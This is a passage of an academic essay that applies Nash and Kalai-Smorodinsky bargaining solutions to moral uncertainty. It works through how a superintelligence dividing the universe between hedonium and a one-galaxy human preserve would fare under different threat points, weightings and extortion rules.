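Kaczmarek and colleagues list the conditions that lead to Nash's rule. In plain words, they are:

1. Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
2. Pareto optimality: no other option is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
3. Symmetry: parties in identical positions end up with identical gains.
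4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the agreement.

Nash's original rule maximizes the product of the gains, without exponents. Giving theories different weights breaks the symmetry condition, because two theories with the same utilities but different credences no longer gain equally. If we drop symmetry, keep the other conditions, and require every party to gain something, the solution must still maximize a product of gains, but the exponents can be any positive weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences as exponents. Lloyd finds this choice poorly motivated. Kaczmarek and colleagues keep equal weights and let credence determine how much of the decision-maker's resources each representative owns.

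In the parliament, adding a losing option such as the human-run universe could change the winner. The fourth condition prevents this in a Nash bargain, as long as adding the option doesn't move the threat point.

Nash's rule can also be justified by modeling the bargaining process. Greaves's undated talk *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* cites a 1986 result by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky that two parties who take turns making offers settle close to the Nash solution when they lose very little by waiting. Moral theories don't become impatient, however, so the four conditions are probably the better argument here.

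### Why stakes and copies make no difference

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate scale invariance with an example in which Jane is giving away her savings. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. A fertility charity is best according to total utilitarianism, a contraception charity is best according to anti-natalism, and a malaria charity has moderate value according to both.

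If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If the representatives fail to agree, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The effects cancel out, so the value is 0 on both theories. If all the money goes to malaria, the value is 3 on both theories and the product of the two values is 9, the highest possible. Multiplying the anti-natalist values by ten also multiplies every option's product by ten, so the malaria charity still has the highest product, 90.

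Because credences are the exponents, multiplying theory H's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice between options therefore does not depend on k, the ratio between the stakes on the two theories, which determined what humanity received under expected choiceworthiness.

One drawback of the Nash bargain is that a theory on which hardly anything matters has as much bargaining power as one on which the stakes are enormous, if their credences are equal. Only the relative sizes of stakes within a theory can affect the outcome, and only when there are more than two options.

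Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the bargain either, though it can change the choice under the favourite-theory rule. If we split theory A's credence of 0.9 among ten copies, we replace one factor with an exponent of 0.9 by ten equal factors with exponents of 0.09. Their product is the same, because x^a × x^b = x^(a + b).

### Splitting in proportion to credence

Suppose a decision-maker divides a budget between two causes, each favoured by a different moral theory, and each theory's value rises linearly with its cause's share. Each theory's gains are measured from its worst outcome, in which its cause gets nothing. If p is the credence in the first theory and x is its cause's share, the Nash bargain maximises x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p). The logarithm of this, p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x), peaks where p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), or x = p. Each cause therefore gets a share equal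 to the credence in its theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the same result for any two theories that disagree about two options, where x is the probability of choosing an option. In her talk, Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Under the Nash bargain, this person eats meat with a probability of 90%, however serious the wrong would be. If they maximised expected choiceworthiness, they would probably abstain.

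A theory with diminishing returns gets a smaller share of the resources than its credence. Lloyd's donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. If value on the health theory rises with the square root of its share, health charities get only about half the budget when the threat point is a lottery between the two theories' favourite options. Lloyd also gives half when gains are measured from each theory's worst outcome, but the formula then yields three-sevenths, or about 43%. The health theory gets most of its value from the first part of the money, so the rest adds less to the product.

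### When a compromise wins

More options make room for compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options, where the first number is the value on theory 1 and the second the value on theory 2:

- Option a: (1, 0)
- Option b: (0.7, 0.7)
- Option c: (0, 1)

Counting from zero, the Nash solution is option b whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The limits are the credences at which a small shift in probability away from b starts to raise the score. Starting from b, a shift of one percentage point towards a raises the value on theory 1 by 0.003, which is 3/7 of a percent of 0.7, and lowers the value on theory 2 by 0.007, which is 1 percent. This raises the score only if 3/7 of theory 1's credence exceeds theory 2's credence, so the upper limit is a credence of 0.7 in theory 1. At 0.8, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of b and a one-third chance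 of a. The lower limit follows in the same way from shifting towards c.

A better compromise wins over a wider range of credences. If option b were worth 0.99 on both theories, it would win at any credence between 0.01 and 0.99. The galaxy preserve is an extreme example, since it is worth almost 1 on theory A and exactly 1 on theory H.

### One galaxy for humanity

The results for the galaxy model in the rest of this section are original work. They measure each theory's gains from zero, which is the value of humans getting nothing on theory H and of humans getting everything on theory A. No single division of the universe is that bad on both theories, so this threat point is only a baseline for measuring gains. Other threat points lead to different results.

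For a human share h of up to one galaxy, the score is (1 − h)^(1 − p) × (h/s)^p. Apart from the constant s, this is the budget problem, so the score rises until h reaches p. If h reaches the satiation point s first, the score falls from there, because more than one galaxy adds no value on theory H. The human share is therefore the smaller of s and p. Here s is one in 100 billion and p is 0.1, so humans get the whole galaxy.

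| Human share | Gain on A | Gain on H | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of a galaxy | 0.999999999999 | 0.1 | 0.794 |
| Half a galaxy | 0.999999999995 | 0.5 | 0.933 |
| One galaxy | 0.99999999999 | 1 | 0.999999999991 |
| Ten galaxies | 0.9999999999 | 1 | 0.99999999991 |
| A tenth of the universe | 0.9 | 1 | 0.910 |
| Everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result would be the same if H's credence, p, were 0.001 or one in a billion. Humanity gets less than a galaxy only when p drops below one in 100 billion. At one in a trillion, humanity gets a tenth of a galaxy.

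The exact shape of theory H's value function, which rises in a straight line and then stops abruptly, matters little. With the square-root version, humans still get exactly one galaxy. If each additional galaxy closed half of the remaining gap to full value, they would get about 33. If one galaxy provided 99% of the possible value and all the others together provided the last 1%, they would get one. So, unlike in the parliament, this slightly greedier theory does no better than theory H.

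Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry about fanaticism, and they derive a condition under which the Nash solution is the favourite option of a low-credence theory. With the galaxy model's numbers, the condition reduces to p being larger than s, which the preserve easily meets. They explain that a low-credence theory tends to get its favourite option when the threat point is far worse for the more probable theory than for its rival. That is true here, since A's gains are measured from a universe given entirely to humans.

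However, fanaticism usually seems objectionable because of how much is lost according to the more probable theories. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them. If she divided her money by a Nash bargain with gains measured from zero, a credence of one in a billion in the insect theory, and value linear in money on both theories, the insects would get a billionth of it. Theory A loses even less to the preserve, about one part in 100 billion.

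### Many theories with small demands

The same reasoning applies to more theories. Suppose there are several theories like H, each of which values only its own domain. One might require a galaxy for humans, another a galaxy for wild animals, and another a region that nobody ever touches. Theory A, with credence q, favours hedonium everywhere, and R is the share of resources left for hedonium after the other theories' domains are set aside.

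At the Nash solution, each domain grows until it reaches its theory's satiation point or its share equals the theory's credence times R/q, whichever comes first. As long as all the demands are small, R is close to 1, so a theory gets its full demand if its credence exceeds roughly that demand times q. If q is 0.9, a theory that demands one galaxy needs a credence of more than about nine in a trillion.

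If 1,000 theories each had a credence of 0.0001 and a demand for one galaxy, all of them would get one, and theory A would lose a hundred-millionth of the universe. Humanity would also keep its galaxy if A's credence were split among ten versions of A that differ on what should fill the other galaxies. Those versions would divide the other galaxies in proportion to their credences.

A large demand may be only partly met. Suppose A has a credence of 0.85, H has 0.1, and a wilderness theory with a credence of 0.05 demands half the universe. Humans get their galaxy, and the wilderness gets about 5.6% of the universe. This is slightly more than 5% because the humans' galaxy takes up almost none of the 10% that H's credence would support, and the other two theories divide the rest.

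A human theory with no satiation point gets a share p. The table shows how many of 100 billion galaxies humans receive if there are only two theories.

| Human theory's demand | Credence 0.1 | Credence one in a million | Credence one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A million galaxies | 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| No limit | 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 |

A credence of 0.1 is thus far more than is needed to satisfy a modest theory, but it determines the exact size of the domain that an insatiable theory receives. People who disagree about whether the credence in H should be 0.1 or 0.001 would still agree that H should get the galaxy.

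All of this assumes that what happens in one theory's domain has no value or disvalue under another. If a human galaxy were bad under some theory because of the suffering in it, that theory's representative would resist the preserve, however small.

Theories on which nothing matters cause a different problem, which Greaves's talk lists among the open questions. If all options are equally good on some theory, its gain is always zero. The product of the gains is then zero for every option, and the bargain gives almost no guidance. This happens even if the credence in such a theory is only one in a million. The obvious fix is to leave out any theory on which no option is better than the threat point, since its representative has nothing to bargain for.

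### A tenth of the universe, or a one-in-ten chance of it

In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, James can't tell whether his charity budget would do more good if spent on poverty or on animal welfare. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money, and the Nash bargain recommends a split even when value rises linearly with spending on both theories. Under expected choiceworthiness, he should then give everything to one cause unless the two are exactly tied. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to dividing resources by a Nash bargain concerns lotteries.

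The Nash bargain is indifferent between splitting the money and holding a lottery for all of it. If James has a credence of 0.3 in the theory that favours animals, he can give 30% of his budget to animal charities or give them a 30% chance of the whole budget. Each theory assigns the same expected value to both options, so their scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide. They conclude that the bargain recommends splitting for the wrong reason. Lloyd is less sure that the indifference is implausible.

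They consider one defence of gambling. If many donors faced the same choice and each flipped a weighted coin, the total would be divided in about the right proportions, so it would hardly matter whether any one donor split or gambled. They reject this because it uses an answer about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors. The defence is even weaker for dividing the universe, because there is only one decision and so nothing to average over.

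The objection fully applies to a human theory on which more resources are always better. If that theory has a credence of 0.1, the bargain ranks ten billion galaxies for humans equally with a 10% chance that they get everything and a 90% chance that they get nothing.

The lottery does not apply to the galaxy, which humans get for certain. Utility on theory H cannot go above 1, so its average reaches 1 only if humans get at least one galaxy under every outcome of the lottery. An even chance of two galaxies or none has the same average loss on theory A as one galaxy for certain, but it lowers the average utility on theory H to 0.5 and the score to about 0.93.

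In general, humans are certain to get their domain when p is larger than s. When p is smaller, the theory gets either part of what it demands or a chance of getting all of it. At a credence of one in a trillion, humans would get either a tenth of a galaxy or a one-in-ten chance of a whole one. If anything less than a galaxy were worthless on theory H, the gamble would be strictly better. Similarly, a theory with a credence of 0.1 that demands half the universe would get either a tenth of the universe for certain or a one-in-five chance of half. The galaxy is also no longer certain if A's gains are measured from the preserve instead of from zero, because humans then get only a tenth of it or a one-in-ten chance of it.

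Favoring lotteries also breaks a rule of expected utility theory, that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. If James's credences are equal, giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals both score 0, because each is the worst outcome on one of the theories. A coin flip between them scores 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this as an objection in itself, since any method that really differs from expected choiceworthiness has to break one of expected utility theory's axioms.

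### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that the best a party could hope for affects what it can reasonably settle for, even if everyone knows the party won't get it. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this condition with monotonicity and proved that the new set of four conditions also leads to a single solution for two parties. Monotonicity requires that a party not end up with less if the most it could get goes up for every level of utility the other party might demand.

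The Nash solution can violate this. With the three options from before and equal credences, option b wins and each theory gets 0.7. If we add an option worth 1 on theory 1 and 0.65 on theory 2, then for any utility theory 1 gets, theory 2 can get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution is now the new option, so theory 2's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and that fraction is as high as the options allow. In the example, each theory's utility rises from 0.7 to about 0.74.

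In the galaxy model, the largest possible gain is 1 on both theories, so the solution is the share at which 1 − h = h/s. This gives h = s/(1 + s), which falls short of a full galaxy by one part in 100 billion. If the Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, humanity would get all but a few of them.

However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not use credences. That makes little difference for a theory with a small demand, but a human theory that is never satisfied would get half the universe, even if its credence were one in a million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the solution as an alternative but do not investigate it, and applying it to moral uncertainty would require adding weights. A simple way is to make the fractions proportional to the credences, so that A's is nine times H's. Humans would then get only about a ninth of the galaxy, although theory A would lose less than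 one part in 100 billion by giving up the other eight-ninths.

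## What happens if the theories do not agree: choosing the threat point

Humanity kept the whole galaxy in the Nash bargain because the calculation measured each theory's gains from a threat point of zero. Other threat points can cut the human share to a tenth of a galaxy or to nothing, even with the same theories and credences.

Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree how to divide it, and an extra pound is worth the same to each of them however much they have. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the Nash solution gives each of them £50. If one would get £40 without an agreement and the other nothing, an agreement adds only £60. The Nash solution splits that equally, so the first person ends up with £70 and the second with £30.

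As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, a party that gains little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position because it can more easily walk away.

### Why no fact settles the question

When a union bargains with a company, both sides know roughly what a strike would cost them. Moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, and if a person's imaginary representatives fail to agree, nothing in particular happens. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think the task is simply to find a threat point that makes the whole method give satisfactory advice. They suggest several:

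- The worst option: each theory's gains start from the value of its worst available option.
- The worst option on the Pareto frontier: the frontier consists of the options that nobody can improve for one theory without making things worse for another. Gains start from each theory's worst option among these.
- A random dictator: a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to that theory's credence.
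- An outside default: for example, the decision-maker does nothing, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

They look for results that hold for all of these where possible, without choosing between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead start from what each representative could do with a share of the decision-maker's resources.

If people choose a threat point for the result it produces, the bargain can't give that result much independent support. Someone who already thinks humans should keep the Milky Way can pick a threat point that leads there, and someone who disagrees can pick another. So it matters whether there are good reasons for a threat point apart from what it does for humanity.

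### The galaxy under each threat point

The results for the galaxy in this section are original work, like the earlier ones. A single formula covers all the cases.

Let L be the share of all resources that A's representative would lose if the talks failed, compared with hedonium everywhere. Let g be the human share that is exactly as good as failure according to theory H. A's representative will never concede more than L, and H's representative will never accept less than g.

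At the threat point, the value on theory A is 1 − L and the value on theory H is g/s. If humans get a share h of up to one galaxy, the gain on A is (1 − h) − (1 − L), or L − h. The gain on H is h/s − g/s, or (h − g)/s. The Nash score is therefore

(L − h)^(1 − p) × ((h − g)/s)^p

The score is highest where its logarithm is highest. Apart from a constant, the logarithm is (1 − p) log(L − h) + p log(h − g). Its slope is zero when

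p/(h − g) = (1 − p)/(L − h)

Cross-multiplying gives p(L − h) = (1 − p)(h − g), and the terms in ph cancel. This leaves

h = pL + (1 − p)g

The human share is thus the credence-weighted average of the most that A's representative would concede and the least that H's would accept, capped at one galaxy.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a more general version for any two theories that disagree about two options. They draw the line through the two options and extend or shorten it until one end is only as good as the threat point on the first theory and the other end is only as good as the threat point on the second. They then find the random dictator's lottery between those ends. The Nash solution is the available point closest to that lottery.

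The table gives the results in galaxies, out of 100 billion, with p = 0.1.

| Threat point | Most that A's side would concede (L) | Least that H's side would accept (g) | Weighted average | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all divisions | 100 billion | 0 | 10 billion | 1 |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random dictator, if H's favourite is one galaxy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
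| Random dictator, if H's favourite is everything | 10 billion | 0.1 | 1 billion | 1 |
| Nobody builds anything and humans keep Earth | 100 billion | almost 0 | 10 billion | 1 |
| Someone builds an AI that serves A anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When g is zero, humans get the whole galaxy if L is at least ten galaxies. The result therefore depends on whether A's side would lose a lot or almost nothing if the theories did not agree. At each threat point in the table, L is either at most one galaxy or at least ten billion, so the exact credence in H matters little unless it is tiny.

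### An option that nobody wants

The worst-option rule is the simplest, and it favours humanity in the galaxy model, but it lets hopeless options affect the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this worry with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and receives four applications. His credence is split between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

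| Application | All-species version | Humans-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a human disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The leaflets are better than the rat experiments on one theory and equally good on the other. In their view, Abdullah should therefore choose among the first three options exactly as he would have if nobody had proposed the experiments. They call this principle independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives. An option is dominated if another option is better on at least one theory and at least as good on all the others. The principle is weaker than Nash's condition about irrelevant alternatives, which also covers options that aren't dominated.

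Their figures show how the worst-option rule violates it. Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat experiments, the worst available values are 10 and 0. The disease programme then has gains of 5 and 9, with a product of 45, while cash and leaflets both score 0 because each is the worst option on one theory. With the rat experiments on the list, the worst values are −50 and 0. Cash now has gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, and the disease programme has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Adding the rat experiments, which Abdullah would never fund, therefore changes his choice from the disease programme to cash.

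The frontier version prevents this. The rat experiments are not on the frontier, so the threat point stays at 10 and 0 and the disease programme wins either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to prefer the frontier version, but not as a reason to prefer bargaining to expected choiceworthiness. Dominated options can also distort a common scale based on the spread of values, as the doomsday button did under variance voting. Considering only the options on the frontier fixes that too.

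The same argument cuts the human share in the galaxy model, because the preserve dominates every division that gives humans more than one galaxy, including the human-run universe. Once we discard those divisions, the preserve is the worst remaining option for A's representative. He would lose only one galaxy if the talks failed, and the bargain gives humans a tenth of that galaxy.

The principle is hard to object to, but the frontier version has an odd consequence. Take the slightly greedier version of theory H, on which the galaxies beyond the first provide the last 1% of the value. The human-run universe is then on the frontier, because it is the best option on theory H. It is also the worst option for A's representative, so L jumps from one galaxy to 100 billion, and the human share jumps from a tenth of a galaxy to the whole Milky Way. This would happen even if the other galaxies provided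 only a billionth of the value. A good method should not depend so heavily on whether extra galaxies are worth nothing or almost nothing.

A large demand by a theory that has nothing to do with humans can also protect the human domain. Suppose again that a wilderness theory with a credence of 0.05 demands half the universe. Giving the wilderness its half is on the frontier, because any change would be worse on the wilderness theory. A's representative could now lose half the universe, so humans get their whole galaxy even on the frontier version. The wilderness gets about 2.8% of the universe, half of what it gets when we measure from zero.

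### A random dictator

Greaves used the random dictator as the threat point in her talk. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, also thought this was the natural choice. The commenter reasoned that if the theories made no trades, each would get its way with a probability equal to its credence.

If there are only two options, the representatives then always stay at the threat point, as Greaves points out. Any lottery that is better than the threat point on one theory is worse on the other. For example, if an AI can choose only between hedonium everywhere and the preserve, humanity gets a one-in-ten chance of the galaxy.

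The lottery also requires each theory to have a single favourite option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the threat point is undefined when several options tie for first place on one theory and the other theories rank those options differently. They set the problem aside, but theory H has such a tie, because its dictator could equally well choose a tenth of a galaxy for humans or a whole one.

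We could let chance break the tie. Suppose H's dictator takes the whole universe with probability q and otherwise takes one galaxy. Humans get the full galaxy unless q is below about one in a billion, which would mean the tie-breaking rule chose a modest human share almost every time.

Another problem is that credences may be counted twice, as chances in the lottery and as exponents in the Nash formula. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested equal exponents if the bargain starts from the lottery, because the lottery already favours the more probable theory. Credences should affect the exponents only if the bargain starts from a neutral point.

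The commenter tested this with two theories, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Their values x and y can be any non-negative numbers with x² + y² no greater than 1, so there is a curved frontier with room for compromise. The less probable theory's value at the Nash solution is:

- 0.29, starting from the lottery with equal exponents
- 0.32, starting from zero with credences as exponents
- 0.16, starting from the lottery with credences as exponents

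The commenter gave 0.16 for the bargain that starts from zero. This seems to be a slip, since 0.16 is the figure for counting the credences twice. With the correct figures, the two ways of counting the credences once give nearly the same result, and counting them twice roughly halves what the less probable theory gets.

In her talk, Greaves uses credences both as the exponents and as each theory's chance of being dictator. In the galaxy model, H's dictator would then have to take at least 91 galaxies for humans to end up with one. With equal exponents, 19 would be enough. If he takes only the one galaxy humans need, they get a tenth of a galaxy in both cases.

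### An outside default

An outside default avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on the list of options or the theories' favourites. For an individual, someone in the LessWrong discussion proposed using a typical person's life as the default. No theory should then do worse than it would if the person were kind to their family, gave something to charity, told white lies, cheated a little on taxes and didn't murder anyone. There is no such default for a superintelligence, because nobody has any experience of what one typically does.

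One candidate for the threat point is that nobody builds anything and humans keep Earth. The other galaxies then stay unused, which is as bad on theory A as giving them all to humans. Earth and its star are worth only a few trillionths on theory H. Both representatives therefore have a great deal to gain from agreeing, and humans get the whole galaxy. Humans would still get it even if keeping Earth provided 99% of the value on theory H, because A's representative would give up one galaxy to win the rest of the universe.

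Another default is that someone builds an AI that serves theory A whatever the representatives decide. This already gives A's representative his best outcome, hedonium everywhere, so he will reject any alternative and humans get nothing.

That result depends on certainty about what happens if the talks fail. Suppose there is some chance that nobody builds anything, and otherwise the AI serves theory A. The expected loss to A's representative is that chance multiplied by 100 billion galaxies. The loss reaches ten galaxies when the chance is one in ten billion, and at that chance or higher, humans get the whole Milky Way. However, this requires a risk of losing all the galaxies. If the only risk to A's representative is a one in a hundred chance that humans end up with one galaxy, the bargain gives humans only a hundredth of a galaxy.

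Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention whatever is best on non-moral grounds. If that means what is best for the people alive now, they might take far more than one galaxy. H's representative would then already have everything that matters on his theory, and the bargain could only return the surplus to A's side. Humans would keep one galaxy. (The Nash score is zero for every option in this case, because H's representative can't gain anything. We have to add the condition that the representatives don't settle for a dominated option.)

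These defaults are, or could be, facts, which makes them more solid than a stipulated lottery but less relevant to morality. If engineers are about to run an AI that ignores humans, that hardly seems to weaken the case for protecting humans. In an ordinary negotiation, it is natural for the stronger party to get more. But the representatives in a moral bargain stand for theories that might be true, and a theory does not become more likely to be true when events happen to favour it.

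### When an improbable theory wins outright

Whether the bargain is fanatical also depends on the threat point. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's condition for an improbable theory to get its favourite of two options outright, that theory's credence divided by the probable theory's credence must be greater than the product of two fractions:

- what the probable theory loses if it gives way, divided by what it still gains over the threat point after giving way
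- what the improbable theory gains over the threat point if it wins, divided by the difference between winning and losing on that theory

In the galaxy model, the ratio of credences is one to nine. If A's side gives way, it loses one galaxy and still gains L − 1 galaxies. If failure is as bad as getting nothing on theory H, the second fraction is 1. The condition is then 1/9 > 1/(L − 1), with L in galaxies. This holds when L is more than ten, the same limit as before. If the threat point gives humans their full galaxy, the improbable theory wins outright.

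The probable theory's representative concedes in such cases because it has a weak bargaining position, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this explanation won't reassure anyone who finds the result fanatical. They think it is unclear whether the condition holds in real cases, because that depends on the threat point.

If the threat point is each theory's worst option, a theory with very little credence can determine how all the money is spent. Suppose Heiyau has a credence of one in a thousand in a theory on which insects can suffer, and the rest in her ordinary theory, on which they can't. On her ordinary theory, spending her savings on people is worth 1 and spending them on insects is worth 0. On the insect theory, these values are reversed. If the threat point is zero for both theories, the Nash bargain gives the insects a thousandth of her savings. But suppose she could also spend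 the money on an atrocity that leaves insects unaffected. The atrocity then becomes the ordinary theory's threat point, while the insect theory's stays at zero. If the atrocity is at least 999 times as bad on her ordinary theory as helping people is good, the bargain gives the insects all of her savings.

She would never consider the atrocity, and it is a poor reason to spend her savings on insects. The frontier version excludes the atrocity as long as it is not the best option on any theory she has some credence in.

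The condition depends only on losses relative to the threat point, so it doesn't distinguish the galaxy case from Heiyau's. The cases seem different because A's representative loses almost nothing, whereas Heiyau's ordinary theory loses the full value of her savings. Someone who thinks it reasonable to protect the galaxy but unreasonable to spend everything on insects has to rely on something outside the formula, such as how much of the total good is at stake.

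### Threats and extortion

So far, the representatives have had no control over the threat point. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his earlier theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what he will do if they fail to agree. They then bargain, with the outcome of carrying out both threats as the threat point. Each party therefore picks his threat for its effect on the bargain, even if he would hate to carry it out.

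In the galaxy case, we can suppose that if the talks fail, a lottery picks one representative, who carries out his threat. A's representative threatens to give humans nothing, which is also what he would like best. H's representative threatens to take the whole universe. He loses nothing by this on his own theory, and threatening to take more than 91 galaxies is enough to win the full Milky Way. Variable threats therefore settle the tie on theory H, because H's representative breaks it in whatever way hurts his opponent most.

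Since nothing outside the Milky Way matters on theory H, H's representative could even threaten to fill the other galaxies with suffering. That would be worse for A's representative than losing those galaxies.

Bostrom saw a similar problem with the parliament early on. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong discussion, he said that he and Ord wanted to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but had not fully specified this rule. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was concerned about delegates who threaten to vote against something important in order to extract concessions from others. The imaginary lottery gives even a single delegate this leverage. If a motion is worth 1,000 to the other delegates, one vote out of 100 changes its chance of passing by one percentage point, so they would give up as much as 10 for that vote. A delegate might therefore oppose motions that his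 theory supports in order to gain concessions.

A Nash bargain doesn't need a dishonest delegate for this to happen. Under the worst-option rule, a terrible outcome affects the result as soon as it is on the list. Take the human theory with no satiation point, which gets a share of p when gains are measured from zero, and let its value be the human share h. Now add an outcome that is worth −M on theory A and 0 on the human theory. A's representative now has 1 + M to lose instead of 1, so the formula gives

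h = p(1 + M)

If M is 1, the outcome is as bad on theory A as a universe of hedonium is good, and the human share doubles from 10% to 20% of the universe. If M is 9, humans get everything.

Terrible outcomes can also weaken the human theory's bargaining position. Suppose we add an outcome worth −N on that theory and zero on theory A. H's representative would accept a negative value to avoid it, so g becomes −N and the formula gives h = p − (1 − p)N. With p = 0.1, the human share falls to zero once N reaches one-ninth.

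| Outcome added to the list | Human share of the universe |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Worth −1 on theory A | 20% |
| Worth −9 on theory A | 100% |
| Worth −0.05 on the human theory | 5.5% |
| Worth −1/9 on the human theory | 0% |
| Worth −1 on both theories | 0% |

The last row shows that an equally bad threat point for both theories favours the more probable one. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, making the threat point one unit worse for the human theory has nine times the effect of making it one unit worse for theory A. This matters because a superintelligence that can fill the universe with hedonium can presumably fill it with suffering too.

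Theory H's share is much harder to reduce by adding terrible outcomes, because H needs only one galaxy. Adding an outcome worth −M on theory A can't raise H's share, since H already has all it needs. Adding an outcome that is terrible on H cuts H's share only if the outcome is about 11 billion times as bad as one galaxy is good. But somebody might think that one galaxy of flourishing humans is enough and that every additional galaxy of tortured humans makes things worse. If each such galaxy is as bad as the first flourishing one is good, a universe full of torture is 100 billion times as bad as the preserve is good. Humanity would then get nothing under the worst-option rule.

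### Rules that would exclude threats

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion attributes the trouble to the delegates' intelligence. Clever delegates, especially ones simulated by a superintelligent AI, might invent unexpected tactics, and the commenter doubts that these would bring the parliament closer to the right answer. The commenter suggests a fixed procedure for deciding which deals a delegate accepts, or even a procedure merely inspired by parliaments. The Nash formula is of the second kind. It rules out tactics during the talks, but as the table shows, threats can still affect the outcome through the threat point.

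One could also rule out threats that a party would not carry out. In ordinary bargaining theory, this can change the results. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analysed a version of Nash's model without commitment and could recover his results only by making additional assumptions. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Moral theories have no later meetings in which to punish each other, so this defence of Nash's threats doesn't apply to them.

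Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a related rule for bargaining among several parties, some of whom can form a coalition and threaten the rest. A coalition may threaten only an outcome that its own members would reach if they bargained among themselves, given what smaller groups could threaten. The natural counterpart for a single theory is that its representative may threaten only what he would choose if he were in charge. This stops A's representative from threatening to torture humans, because he would rather use the resources for hedonium. It does not stop H's representative from threatening to take the universe, or even to fill it with suffering, because on theory H these are as good as anything else that includes a human galaxy. A more realistic human-protective theory would surely condemn the suffering, but it might not condemn taking the universe.

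The frontier version excludes outcomes that no theory favours, but people who are uncertain about morality may have a tiny credence in strange theories. Suppose someone has a credence of one in a billion in a theory on which all sentient beings deserve to suffer. A universe of suffering is then on the frontier, and it counts as the worst outcome for A's representative despite the tiny credence in that theory. The random dictator handles this better because it would give that universe only a one-in-a-billion chance, though a large enough M can make even that chance matter.

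Another way to keep out threats is to use an outside default as the threat point and forbid the representatives from changing it. How well this works depends on the default. The LessWrong discussion raises the case of an AI that combines several value systems and designs its successor. Some of those value systems could vote for a successor that leaves the others out, and a commenter reported that participants at two workshops in Boston had looked for a voting rule that reliably prevents this and had found none. A Nash bargain gives every theory a veto over any outcome that is worse for it than the threat point. If the default is that nobody builds anything and humans keep Earth, H's representative can therefore block a successor that ignores humanity altogether. But he can't if the default is that an AI serving theory A takes over anyway, because the successor is then no worse than what he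 already faces.

A general ban on extortion would need a default of its own, because a demand counts as extortion if the person making it threatens to leave others worse off than they are entitled to be. We would therefore have to know what each theory was entitled to before the talks began. If humans are entitled to nothing beyond Earth, H's representative commits extortion when he threatens to take the universe. If a credence of 0.1 entitles him to a tenth of the universe, he could claim ten billion galaxies in the same negotiation without threatening anyone, and he makes a large concession when he settles for one galaxy.

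## Giving each theory its own resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose such an entitlement in their Moral Marketplace Theory, which appeared in August 2025. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in that theory. He can spend his share alone, as his theory recommends, or make contracts with the other representatives. He signs a contract only if it leaves him better off, by his theory's standards, than if everyone acted alone. The threat point is therefore the outcome in which everyone acts alone.

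Two of the coauthors had worked out earlier versions in 2022. Plant described the idea informally, comparing it to a disagreement among friends about where to have dinner. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* turned it into an economic model.

### Splitting and trading

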